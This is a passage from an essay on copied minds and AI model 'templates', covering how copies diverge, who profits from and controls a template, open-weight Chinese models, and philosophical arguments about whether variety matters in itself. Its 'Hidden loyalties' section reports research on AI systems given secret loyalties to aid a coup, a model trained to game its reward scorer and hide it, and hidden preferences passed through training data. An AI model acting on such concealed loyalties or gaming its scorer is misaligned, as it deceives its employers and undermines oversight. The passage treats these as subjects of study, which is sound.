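Copies could diverge quickly in some respects and hardly at all in others. Memories and skills should change fastest, because copies use and add to them every day. Research on separated twins offers some support. Horvath and Fabricant's *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* found an average gap of 5.8 IQ points between twins with similar schooling, 12.1 where their schooling differed more, and 15.1 where it differed most. ScienceAlert's *Identical twins can have significant IQ differences shock study reveals* reports that 15.1 points is roughly the gap between strangers, but only 10 of the 87 pairs were in that group.

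A common origin can also make skills converge again. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* describes identical twins from China and Denmark who grew up apart and became more alike in IQ as they got older. Among siblings with no genetic link, the average gap grew from 10.7 points to 14.1. Likewise, a copy that changed careers might lose some of the differences it had picked up in the first one.

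Values would probably change more slowly. Twins who grow up in different families have similar social attitudes, and employers would have reason to replace any copy whose loyalties shifted. The differences that survived would tend to be those employers could not detect or did not mind.

Hidden flaws may change least of all, because a copy has no reason to correct a mistake it has never noticed. Suppose the tax accountant misunderstood a pension rule before the scan, and one copy becomes an auditor while another manages a hospital. After twenty years they have little in common, but if neither has ever had to apply the rule, both still have it wrong. Two copies with very different careers could also both keep a tendency to trust anyone who sounds confident.

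Even copies who encounter the flaw may lose what they learned when they are restarted. Suppose the pension rule comes up in one case out of 10,000, and each copy handles 1,000 cases a year and learns from its first mistake. After ten years without a restart, 63% of copies would have corrected the error. With staggered yearly restarts, only about 5% would have corrected it at any time, and that share would never rise unless the owner put the correction into the saved file. Restarts that keep copies loyal therefore also preserve their weaknesses. If the flaw appears only in a market crash, all the copies will still have it when the crash comes, however long they have been running.

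### Agents and descendants of one AI model

Today's AI models in effect restart with every new conversation. Developers can let an agent keep more of its experience by having it write notes and read them at the start of its next session. Two agents with a year of different notes might behave quite differently. But they still run on the same weights, and a note helps with a flaw only if someone or the agent itself has noticed it. If all the agents read from one shared file of lessons, the notes will also make them change together.

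Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, changes the weights and could produce deeper differences. But Kim and colleagues and *SynthAVE* found that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. With the error correlations in *SynthAVE*, even a very large panel from one family would be equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges, compared with about 2.9 if every model came from a different family. Neither study followed models as they diverged, and members of a family can differ in size as well as in later training, so these figures don't show how fast a descendant's errors diverge from those of the original model.

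Later training can also make models from different origins more alike, as it did with the assistants that Peter and colleagues studied. A thousand fine-tuned descendants might therefore vary more in specialist knowledge than a thousand copies would, but still share whatever habits their developers trained into all of them.

### Evidence of real divergence

An assessor should first ask how long copies run and what they retain after a restart. If the oldest copy in a clan started work only a few days ago, the copies have had little time to diverge, whatever their owner claims. If copies keep notes or save new states, the assessor also needs to know whether these stay separate or the owner merges them. The assessor can use a log of updates to see how often the owner has changed every copy in the same way.

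The next step is to measure how the correlation between copies' errors changes with age, using pairs that have worked in different jobs for a day, a month or a year. Each pair should get the same cases, including some from outside its work, because the copies may share a flaw in something that neither practises. If the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.3 over a year, the averaged judgement of a large clan would be worth about 3.3 independent judges, up from 1.7. Accuracy should be measured too, because the correlation would fall similarly if the copies had merely become erratic.

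Finally, the assessor should list the cases that every copy gets wrong and check whether the list gets shorter as the copies age. If the list is as long after a year as after a day, the assessor should still count the clan as one template when estimating the risk that all its members fail together.

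## Who owns a template and what power that gives

Whoever owns the template of a large clan can make decisions for all its copies at once. The owner earns a fee on the work the copies do and controls who may run them, how many may run, and what changes are made to the saved file. Income and control need not go together. A developer who gives a model away earns nothing from its users, but the developer's training still shapes how every copy behaves.

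### The fee an owner can charge

Suppose a copy of the best template does work worth $105,000 a year, a copy of the next best does work worth $100,000, and both need the same computer. If employers can have the runner-up for the cost of that computer, they will pay the owner of the best template at most $5,000 a year for each copy, or about 5% of the copy's output, however talented the original person was. At that fee, a billion copies would still bring the owner $5 trillion a year.

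If the rival improves until its work is worth $104,000, the largest possible fee falls to $1,000, and an equally good rival removes it altogether. An owner can charge more when switching is costly:

largest yearly fee = yearly lead + (switching cost / years of use)

If moving one job to a rival template costs $6,000 and the employer expects to keep the new template for three years, the current template's owner can charge $2,000 a year more than an equally good rival. Switching can also be slow. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one AI model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

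Owners can also charge more when customers don't see templates as interchangeable. In the elasticity model used earlier to estimate market shares, an owner with a small market share earns most by charging a fee equal to the price divided by the elasticity. That fee is 20% of the price at an elasticity of 5 but only 2% at an elasticity of 50, so a comedian's clan might earn more per copy than a contract lawyer's.

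High fees can make a population more varied. In the earlier example of a 5% lead at an elasticity of 50, the better template would have about 11 times as many copies as the other. A fee equal to half the lead would reduce that to about three times, and a fee equal to the whole lead would make the numbers roughly equal. Employers pay for this variety, because the fee gives the benefit of the better template to its owner.

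The fee also has to repay the cost of creating the template. If a million copies each bring in $5,000 a year, an investor who spent $10 billion would need two years to recover the money. Investors who expect a close rival within one year won't fund the template.

### Four possible owners

The law could give the rights in a template to the original person, the copies, the firm or lender that paid, or the public. If the holder could enforce those rights, the likely effects would be:

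| Holder | Price of a copy's work | Investment in new templates | Copies' freedom | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person | Above cost, within the limit set by rivals | People have a reason to agree to a scan, but investors risk a later refusal | Depends on the terms the original sets | Higher if owners limit how many copies run |
| The copies | Near cost, unless the clan limits its numbers | Weak, unless copies can commit to repaying it | Greatest, though debt and clan rules may restrict it | Higher if copies start new lines of work |
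| Firm or lender | Above cost, within the limit set by rivals | Strong while the lead lasts | Least | Fees leave room for rivals, unless one firm buys them up |
| The public | Near the cost of computing | Weak, unless someone pays for other reasons | No one can protect every copy | Many adapted versions of a few originals |

### What the original person could claim

The closest precedents concern human cells, because laboratories can also multiply them indefinitely. In 1976, surgeons at the University of California's medical centre in Los Angeles removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. According to Moore's complaint, his physician, David Golde, had already arranged to use part of the spleen for research and didn't tell him. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells and made deals that were worth at least $440,000 to himself and the university and gave him rights to 75,000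 shares.

In *John Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court's majority assumed Moore's allegations were true and held that he could sue his doctor, Golde, for hiding Golde's research and financial interests. But Moore could not sue for conversion, which means interfering with someone else's property. The majority reasoned that the patented cell line was legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body, and feared that a property claim would expose researchers to lawsuits if they later received a sample, even if they knew nothing of the deception. If courts treated templates the same way, a company would have to disclose its plans before scanning someone, but that person would have no property claim to the copies' earnings.

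One part of the California Supreme Court's reasoning would not apply to copied minds. Moore had argued that if people have rights in their name and face, they should also have rights in their genetic material. The court replied that the substances Golde wanted to manufacture have the same structure in everyone. But an employer copies a lawyer because she is better than other lawyers.

Henrietta Lacks's family has obtained money only through settlements. Doctors took cells from her tumour in 1951 without her knowledge, and laboratories have grown them ever since as the HeLa line. Her estate accused several companies of profiting unjustly from them. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 and Novartis in early 2026, on terms that are not public (PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026)). Viatris settled in March 2026, when a case against Ultragenyx was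 still open, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026). Private settlements set no precedent, so it remains unclear what another family could claim. The case also suggests that if scanning destroyed the original brain, the rights to the scan could pass to an estate, while copies who remembered being that person got nothing.

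Laws on digital likenesses give people more control. Since 2025, California has limited contract terms that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or appearance for work the person would otherwise have done. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A similar rule for scans would stop a company from using one vague sentence to buy unlimited rights to the mind of someone without that help. But the Californian law protects only a recognisable voice or appearance, so it might not cover an emulated accountant who was given a new face and voice.

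### Copies that own themselves

Like the members of a cartel, copies who owned themselves could each gain by adding to supply, even when this hurt the group. Suppose a clan of lawyers can fill one million jobs at $100,000 a year or two million at $60,000, and each copy's computer costs $50,000 a year. After paying for computers, the clan has $50 billion a year left with one million members but only $20 billion with two million. Yet while the wage is $100,000, any member can gain by making another copy and taking a share of its earnings. If every member does so, the wage falls towards $50,000 and nothing is left to repay the cost of training.

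Hanson therefore expected some families of uploads to centralise decisions about copying instead of letting members copy themselves freely. Other families might manage with informal rules. By limiting copying, families could sell their labour well above the cost of running a copy, as software companies do, and recover what they had spent on training.

Shulman thought that a clan of self-sacrificing copies would find this easiest, because its members would share stable values and refrain from excess copying without needing courts. The clan could use the profits to pay for further improvements and extend its lead. But its restraint would work only while outsiders could not do the job nearly as well. Otherwise, a rival clan could fill the jobs it left empty, which would limit the first clan's income but increase variety.

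A copy that owned itself could still lack some freedoms. It could start life in debt for the computer it runs on. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society might have to restrict an individual copy's right to sell the valuable knowledge it embodies, because otherwise nobody would have enough reason to pay for training. Unlike a human engineer, a copied engineer might then be unable to leave for a competitor.

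Poverty could also end a copy's life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that economic pressure could cause "obsolete" minds to be erased frequently, because a newer copy would produce more on the same hardware. A copy who owned itself but had no savings might be unable to outbid its replacement for the computer it ran on.

### Firms, lenders and pirates

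A firm that pays for a template needs to stop buyers from multiplying it. The US Supreme Court considered this problem for seeds in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Monsanto had patented soybeans that survive a common weedkiller, and its licence let farmers plant them for only one season. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought cheap beans meant for food or animal feed and planted them. He sprayed his fields with the weedkiller so that only the resistant plants survived, then saved and replanted their seed, producing eight harvests in all.

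Bowman argued that Monsanto's rights over the beans had ended when the first buyer paid for them. The Court held that a buyer may use or resell a patented seed but may not make new copies of it without permission. Otherwise, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned, a patent's protection would last for only one transaction instead of 20 years, and inventors would have less incentive. A template's owner could use the same reasoning against an employer who bought one copy and made a thousand.

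Bowman also argued that the beans had copied themselves. Kagan rejected this "blame-the-bean defense" because Bowman had chosen when to plant, what to spray and which seeds to keep. A copied mind, unlike a bean, could decide to copy itself. The Court left open what happens when a product replicates outside the buyer's control, or when copying is a necessary step in using it, as when a computer copies a program to run it.

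In Hanson's example, a lender who financed a copy would have a claim on its wages but no control over it. If the contract also let the lender choose the copy's trade, or take the saved file when payments stopped, the lender would be close to an owner.

Any owner could lose a template to theft. Shulman expected the incentives to pirate templates to be greater than for any present-day software, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software. Hanson described the danger to the uploads themselves, since one stolen copy could become millions, tortured into working as slaves in hidden places. Uploads might therefore put their brains in skulls designed to self-destruct if someone broke in, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

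Bostrom and Shulman compare this kind of piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that much of a state's wealth might consist of the knowledge inside such minds, so a single theft could ruin the state. Piracy would lower the price of labour, but also discourage investment and leave the stolen copies with no freedom. It would probably reduce variety too, since thieves would have most reason to steal the best template.

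A competitor may be able to imitate a template without stealing the file. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American AI models and replicate their abilities. If imitation is quick, an owner's lead and the fee it can charge won't last long.

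### Giving the template away

When a developer releases a template openly, others can use it for little more than the cost of running it. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use. These models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and adapt them.

Someone still has to pay to train open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the country as having gone "all in" on open-source AI. Investment in open models can therefore continue when a government or company wants influence or expects to earn money in some other way.

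An open licence can also have conditions. Meta licenses its Llama models free to most users, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out must ask for separate permission. The House committees say new Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. So an owner can give away one version to attract users and charge for the next.

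Releasing a template openly increases the number of modified versions more than the number of original templates, and related versions may share many weaknesses. A free template also makes a new one harder to finance, because the new template's owner can charge only for its advantage over the free one.

Releasing a human template would be far harder to justify. Nobody could take the file back, and anyone with a suitable computer could run the person in secret, under any conditions. The original person's consent would not be enough, because the copies would live with the consequences.

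### Changing, withdrawing and biasing every copy

An owner that runs all the copies on its own machines can change them without asking the people who use them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that every copy received. Users noticed immediately because the answers were so odd.

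Owners can also withdraw a template. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after many users complained. A firm whose whole staff came from one template would have more to lose, and the threat of withdrawal might be enough to make the firm obey the owner.

A small, secret bias would be much harder to notice. Suppose copies choose between two equally good suppliers, and the owner makes them pick a favoured one 51% of the time instead of 50%. If 100 million copies each choose once a day, that supplier gains a million orders a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with an ordinary statistical test, an employer would need about 20,000 comparable decisions and would have to know that the unbiased figure was 50%. The employer could use a second template for comparison, as long as its owner had not given it the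 same bias.

Control of a template would be most dangerous in government. Shulman pointed out that a ruler could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", and restart the copies often to prevent drift. There could be one official for every other resident, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler could test the template in advance to learn what every copied soldier would probably do.

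Shulman did not think the result had to be tyranny, since the same officials could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution. The outcome would depend on who chose the saved mind, and a bad choice could be permanent. For treaties between rivals, he proposed inspection teams with members from each side's clan, each able to alert the outside world independently. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that several groups in society should jointly supervise any AI army or police force to prevent a coup.

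Giving copies the vote would give their maker another way to gain power. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. They suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. This would protect other voters but penalize copies who did nothing wrong.

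### Hidden loyalties

A template has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves someone other than the people who employ it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. A developer's leader, or an employee with enough access, could give the systems a loyalty that appeared only at the decisive moment. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

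Experiments suggest that auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the only team without access to the weights and training data failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was not trying to help anyone seize power.

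A hidden preference may also spread more easily between models that share a template. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same liking, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. This generally worked only when both models had started from the same base model. An owner who used one trusted copy to train the others could therefore spread a bias that no one would see in the training data. A model built from a different template would probably not pick it up.

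Behaviour that looks like disloyalty may be unintended, but it can still be dangerous for a company that relies on the model. In November 2025, researchers at CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of their tests. The figure rose to 27% when they told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line than deliberate sabotage.

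### The House report on Chinese models

Worries about Chinese templates led to a congressional report in November 2026. The Republican chairs of two House committees had spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's customised versions of one Chinese model family handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS.

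The House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee argue that a model reflects the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so a buyer may not know which template a product uses. The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations could miss.

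*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees compare Chinese open weight models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks before officials acted. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment. The committees expect the models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because nobody knows where all the adapted versions are.

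The comparison exaggerates some of the risk. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own American servers does not have to send data to China, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the danger. The developer also cannot alter or delete the copy. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use can still spread security weaknesses and the Chinese Communist Party's ideology without any action by Beijing.

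Chinese industry experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the investigation politically driven and say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their point about costs is sound, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in their conclusion. Companies worried about a template's origin still need a better one to use, and the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows that the committees also asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

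### How far competition and open release limit owners

Competition protects employers well against high fees, because they can compare prices and results before they choose, but less well against secret bias, which they may never detect. If a biased template is 5% cheaper than an unbiased one and seems to work as well, employers will favour it.

Open release limits the owner's control more directly. Once an employer has downloaded a template, the owner can no longer withdraw or change that copy. The employer can retrain it, or keep using it when the owner releases a worse version. The owner keeps only the influence that came with the original training, plus whatever influence future versions gain if employers adopt them. The owner also can't stop others from misusing the template. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can strip the safeguards from one highly capable open-weight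 model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Open weights also let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, but may not be enough to find them. The three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment could examine both the weights and the training data, and developers who publish their weights often keep the data private.

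## Deciding whether variety matters for its own sake

A second template may catch mistakes or lead to inventions that the first would miss. If one template could provide all these benefits, they would give its owner no reason to keep another. Some philosophers think there would still be a reason, because variety is valuable for its own sake as well as for its benefits.

### The equal-populations test

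Imagine two populations of a billion minds each. In one, every mind comes from the same template. In the other, each comes from a different original. If the two populations are equally safe, inventive, free and happy, is the uniform one worse in any way?

People who answer no value variety only for its effects, while those who answer yes can then try to name what is lost. If they name having fewer kinds of music, they can't say it matters because listeners would enjoy themselves less, since the test makes both populations equally happy. Anything that still seems missing once such effects are ruled out may be valuable for its own sake.

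No single mind is diverse, so if variety matters for its own sake, that value would have to belong to the group. Baum and Owe don't think this is a problem, because diversity is a property of a group just as height is a property of a person. They contrast it with Napoleon's hat, which people may value for its own sake, but only because of its connection with Napoleon.

The test assumes we can add up the happiness of copies. If a billion minds in exactly the same state share a single experience, the uniform population contains only one mind's worth of happiness, so the two populations do not have equal total happiness.

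### Whether identical minds count separately

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom considers how many experiences occur when two brains are in the same conscious state. He calls the two possible answers Duplication and Unification. Under Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. Under Unification, there is one. Whether there is one person or two is a separate question.

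Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing from the implications of Unification. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, then under Unification the copy would add no pain, so concern about pain would give no reason against making it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every experience would exist whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent pain.

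Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and others mistakenly measure it as 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because observers get it far more often if it is the true temperature. But if each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it, reading 3.1 is as common an experience as reading 2.7.

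The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification as part of his larger claim that all conscious life contains only one person. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until the brains have changed places. If you were one of them, no single swap would move you across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the story raises a puzzle about personal identity but doesn't count against Duplication, because there are two brains with two experiences throughout the operation.

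The argument about copied pain is the most persuasive of these because it needs no assumption about the size of the universe, but it depends on a moral intuition that some people lack. One commenter in an online discussion regarded two synchronised copies as one individual in two places, and thought torturing both was no worse than torturing one.

Bostrom also asks when a second experience would appear. He imagines splitting a computer that runs a mind by dividing every wire and component lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving two insulated halves apart. The second experience must therefore appear when someone inserts the insulation, because only then can each half respond to different inputs. By this reasoning, a machine that performs every small step twice for reliability, and merges the results before the next step, runs only one mind,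 so an assessor would have to count independent computations instead of chips.

The dispute matters mainly for copies that receive exactly the same inputs and have no randomness. It has little bearing on copies at work, because two copies of a lawyer who are reading different contracts are in different states and so have separate experiences even under Unification.

### Dai's hundred simulations

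Even if identical minds have separate experiences, the second might be worth less than the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai supposes that we all live in a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running in sync. The operators have almost run out of money. They can either shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the universe ends, or take a gamble that has a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

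Each option saves one copy on average, so a utilitarian who gives every copy full value should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would too. He thinks this is because extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives.

Some commenters explained the preference as ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people are risk-averse with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so anyone who gives this explanation is already assuming that later copies are worth less than the first. A third doubted the intuition because human intuitions evolved when nobody could be copied.

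Dai's case lacks a comparison, however. If the 100 identical simulations were replaced with 100 different worlds, each as populous and happy as the others, many people would presumably still save one world for certain, because the gamble would probably end all life. If so, their choice in Dai's case may come from a fear of extinction, which would make it weak evidence about the value of copies.

A commenter's example avoids this problem. There are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, and eight of the ten must die. The commenter would kill eight Bobs, so that one of each survives, instead of choosing at random. Two people live either way, so extinction is not the issue. But the commenter's rule lowers each Bob's chance of survival from the 20% everyone would have under a random choice to about 11%, simply because he has copies, while Alice is certain to survive.

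### The angel, the stone and a library of Virgils

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that an angel and a stone together are better than two angels, even though an angel is better than a stone. He wrote that "two natures are better than one only", in a passage reprinted in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*. He held that a universe becomes more perfect by containing more kinds of thing, and that more individuals of one kind do not improve it in the same way.

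Aquinas's reason was theological. In *The Diversity among Things in General*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that God created the world to communicate and represent divine goodness. No one creature can represent it adequately, so God made many kinds, each supplying what others lack. He thought that many individuals of one kind exist only to preserve the kind, and that a kind that cannot perish needs just one member. He also denied that greater numbers could be a goal in themselves, because they have no stopping point. If two worlds were better than one, three would be better still.

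Aquinas's argument gives a critic of template monoculture less support than it seems to. He meant different species when he wrote of different natures, and a billion different people belong to one species just as a billion copies of a lawyer do. Without the premise about God's purpose, only the intuition about the angel and the stone remains.

A blog series on another of Aquinas's works, *Summary Against Modern Thought*, asks at what point adding new kinds of creature stops making the universe better. If every new kind improves it, it is puzzling that so many possible kinds do not exist. In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the historian Arthur Lovejoy traced one answer from Plato onwards, that every kind of thing that can exist does exist. He called this the principle of plenitude.

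Leibniz gave a more limited answer, that God chose the world with as much variety as order allows. In his *Theodicy* (1710), he wrote that it would be unreasonable to fill a library with a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil. But those copies are wasteful because a reader needs only one. A copied lawyer has a life of her own to enjoy, so the comparison does not show that her life is superfluous.

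### Three objects in a space capsule

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903 that we can test a thing for intrinsic value by imagining that it exists alone. Baum and Owe apply this test to diversity. They imagine that the universe is about to end and only the contents of one space capsule will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, even though nobody will ever see the objects.

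Baum and Owe worry that they may value these objects only as the last relics of humanity, so they change the example. The capsule now carries three randomly selected objects, of kinds that have never existed before and that nobody knows anything about. They still hope for one of each kind.

That hope may also come from a wish to avoid risk. Among three unknown kinds, one could be wonderful and another worthless, and a mixed set avoids the risk of ending up with three worthless objects. Their example with people is better in this respect, because they would send three different people rather than three similar ones on the condition that all would live equally well. This applies the equal-populations test to groups of three.

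Baum and Owe do not think diversity matters much compared with other values. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the whole universe to hold as much value as possible, perhaps by repeating one very happy pattern everywhere. One would accept the repetition and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little happiness for variety. Both would prefer the varied population in the equal-populations test, but neither would if the uniform population were much happier.

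### Livermore's copied colonies

In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) argues that a world is better, other things being equal, if the experiences in it are more varied. He holds that only experience has moral importance, so the contents of an uninhabited capsule have none.

In his main example, a society plans to send out colony ships, each carrying enough frozen embryos to start a colony of about a million people. It can build many more ships if they all carry the same set of embryos, split to make identical twins. The colonists will live on the ships in identical conditions, so the colonies will remain very similar.

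Livermore sets aside the usual reasons to prefer different colonies to identical ones. He assumes that there are enough identical colonies to make up for the greater risk that they all fail, and that the colonists don't mind having near doubles elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the identical colonies produce more total well-being. He thinks different colonies still have something in their favour, because people would live a wider range of lives.

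On this view, an assessor should look at the lives copies lead as well as the number of templates. Suppose three copies each spend a year in law, a year in music and a year in medicine. Three others each spend a year in law, and then one spends two years in music, another spends two in medicine, and the third spends a year in each. Both groups have spent three years in total on each kind of work, but only the second group's members have led different lives. Livermore prefers to compare whole lives, so he would call the second group more diverse. A clan whose members had grown apart for decades could therefore be more valuable than one newly copied from the template.

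He does not settle how much well-being to give up for variety. The philosopher William MacAskill's Saturation View tries to answer that question with a formal theory.

### Whether being different is good for a person

Mill thought individuality was part of a good life, but he tended not to distinguish it from freedom and independence of mind. In *Individuality as Difference*, Kahane (2024) tries to separate them by imagining a world of "Identicals", people with the same personality, past and thoughts. No tyrant made them alike, and they are not copies of an original. They choose freely and follow their own values, but always make the same choices. They have the same moral rights as anyone else.

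The Identicals can also be happy, get what they want, know a great deal and achieve impressive things. Their lives would therefore be excellent according to the usual theories of well-being. Kahane thinks each of those lives is missing something. To show that this is more than a lack of diversity in the world, he imagines one Identical among thousands becoming very different from the rest. This hardly makes the world more diverse, but it is momentous for that person.

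The harm is that someone choosing a friend from a crowd of Identicals would have no reason to pick one over another, and that an Identical could be proud of having done something well but not of having done it in her own way. The Identicals would still not be replaceable to those who love them. Someone who loves one of them has a history with her that the others don't share, so a secret swap would be a loss even if nobody noticed.

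Being different benefits a person only when the difference is connected with something worthwhile. Unique fingerprints would not help the Identicals, and originality does not benefit a serial killer. Kahane suggests that being too similar to others is positively bad for a person, and that once someone is distinct enough, each further difference brings a smaller benefit.

As evidence that the wish to be different is old, he cites an Egyptian writer from about four thousand years ago who complained that everything had already been said. Whether fulfilling that wish makes a life better, apart from the satisfaction it brings, still depends on how one responds to the Identicals.

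Kahane also leaves open whom a person has to differ from to count as individual. A copied lawyer could be unlike most people she meets and still have a million near doubles. He thinks someone with a double can remain highly individual if many other people are different. But if one clan made up most of the world, few people would be different from its members.

If Kahane is right, the equal-populations test needs adjusting. Nearly identical minds would lack one part of a good life, so they could match the welfare of the varied population only by having more of something else.

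### Objections to valuing variety for itself

People have good practical reasons to dislike uniformity, and they may still dislike it when a thought experiment rules those reasons out. Someone who pictures Livermore's identical colonies may still half expect the same disease to kill them all, and the Identicals are bound to remind many readers of totalitarian states. This objection applies to every argument that relies on reactions to imagined cases, including those of Livermore and Kahane. It has less force against Baum and Owe's capsule, where nothing can be useful to anybody. It doesn't apply to Aquinas's theological argument, which starts from God's purposes rather than a reaction to a case.

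The philosopher George Sher similarly objects that valuing diversity for itself is a matter of aesthetic taste. Baum and Owe reply that the same objection would rule out almost any claim about intrinsic value. Their reply is fair, but it gives no positive reason to trust the intuition that diversity matters for its own sake.

Another objection is that variety may benefit nobody. Kahane raises it against a view he attributes to Leibniz, that a more diverse world is always better. He doubts that we should make the Identicals different if this would be worse for them. The objection also applies to Aquinas, Baum and Owe, and Livermore, who all hold that variety makes the world or the group better. It does not apply to Kahane's own claim, since he holds that being distinct benefits the person who is distinct.

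Livermore accepts that his view can favour a world where someone is worse off and nobody is better off, if that world is varied enough. He compares this to a familiar problem for people who value equality, whose principle can favour making the rich poorer even when the poor gain nothing. The comparison shows that a respected view has the same problem, but people who reject that view because of it will also reject the idea that variety matters for its own sake.

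Valuing variety can also conflict with equal respect. If a medicine can save either some members of a small, unusual culture or the same number from a large, uniform one, Livermore's view gives a reason to save the first group. He allows that equal respect may outweigh this reason. He thinks variety could count for more in decisions about who will exist. Choosing which templates to run is such a decision. Once the copies exist, the case for treating them equally is much stronger, which counts against the rule that would sacrifice the Bobs.

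The last objection is that some variety is plainly bad. Mathieu Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar point out that adding sick people to a healthy population, or poor people to a rich one, makes it more diverse. Baum and Owe reply that these examples vary the amount of one good thing, whereas people who value diversity usually mean having different kinds of things. This reply doesn't work for pain, which comes in different kinds. Baum and Owe imagine a capsule that must carry three people in excruciating pain, and they tentatively think it would be better if all three had the same kind of pain.

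This objection defeats the simple claim that more diversity is always better. Livermore avoids it by counting only the variety of good experiences and treating suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Critics of a similar theory about individual lives called such unequal treatment of pleasure and pain ad hoc. Livermore replies that well-being and suffering differ too much for us to expect the same rule for both. Kahane also avoids the objection, because he counts only differences related to something worthwhile.

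Under Livermore's rule, an owner also has no excuse for treating a clan's misery as less serious because every copy suffers in the same way. If Duplication is also true, the identical pain of a million copies is a million times as bad as the pain of one.

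## The Saturation View and its critics

Most theories of population ethics accept two principles that together imply a world of identical people can be better than a varied one. William MacAskill showed this in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft from Forethought that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He also proposed a theory that avoids the conclusion. The theory quantifies variety, so a planner could in principle use it to calculate how much happiness to give up for a more varied population.

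### Why most theories favour a monoculture

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but that judgement conflicts with two principles taken together:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, nobody is worse off in the second and somebody is better off, then the second is better.
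- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety consists of a singer with a welfare of 98, a farmer with 99 and a lawyer with 100.

1. Raise the singer and the farmer to 100, but leave their lives as different as before. By Pareto, this world is better than the original.
2. Compare it with a world of three identical lawyers, each at 100. Both worlds have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
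3. The three lawyers are therefore also better than the original singer, farmer and lawyer.

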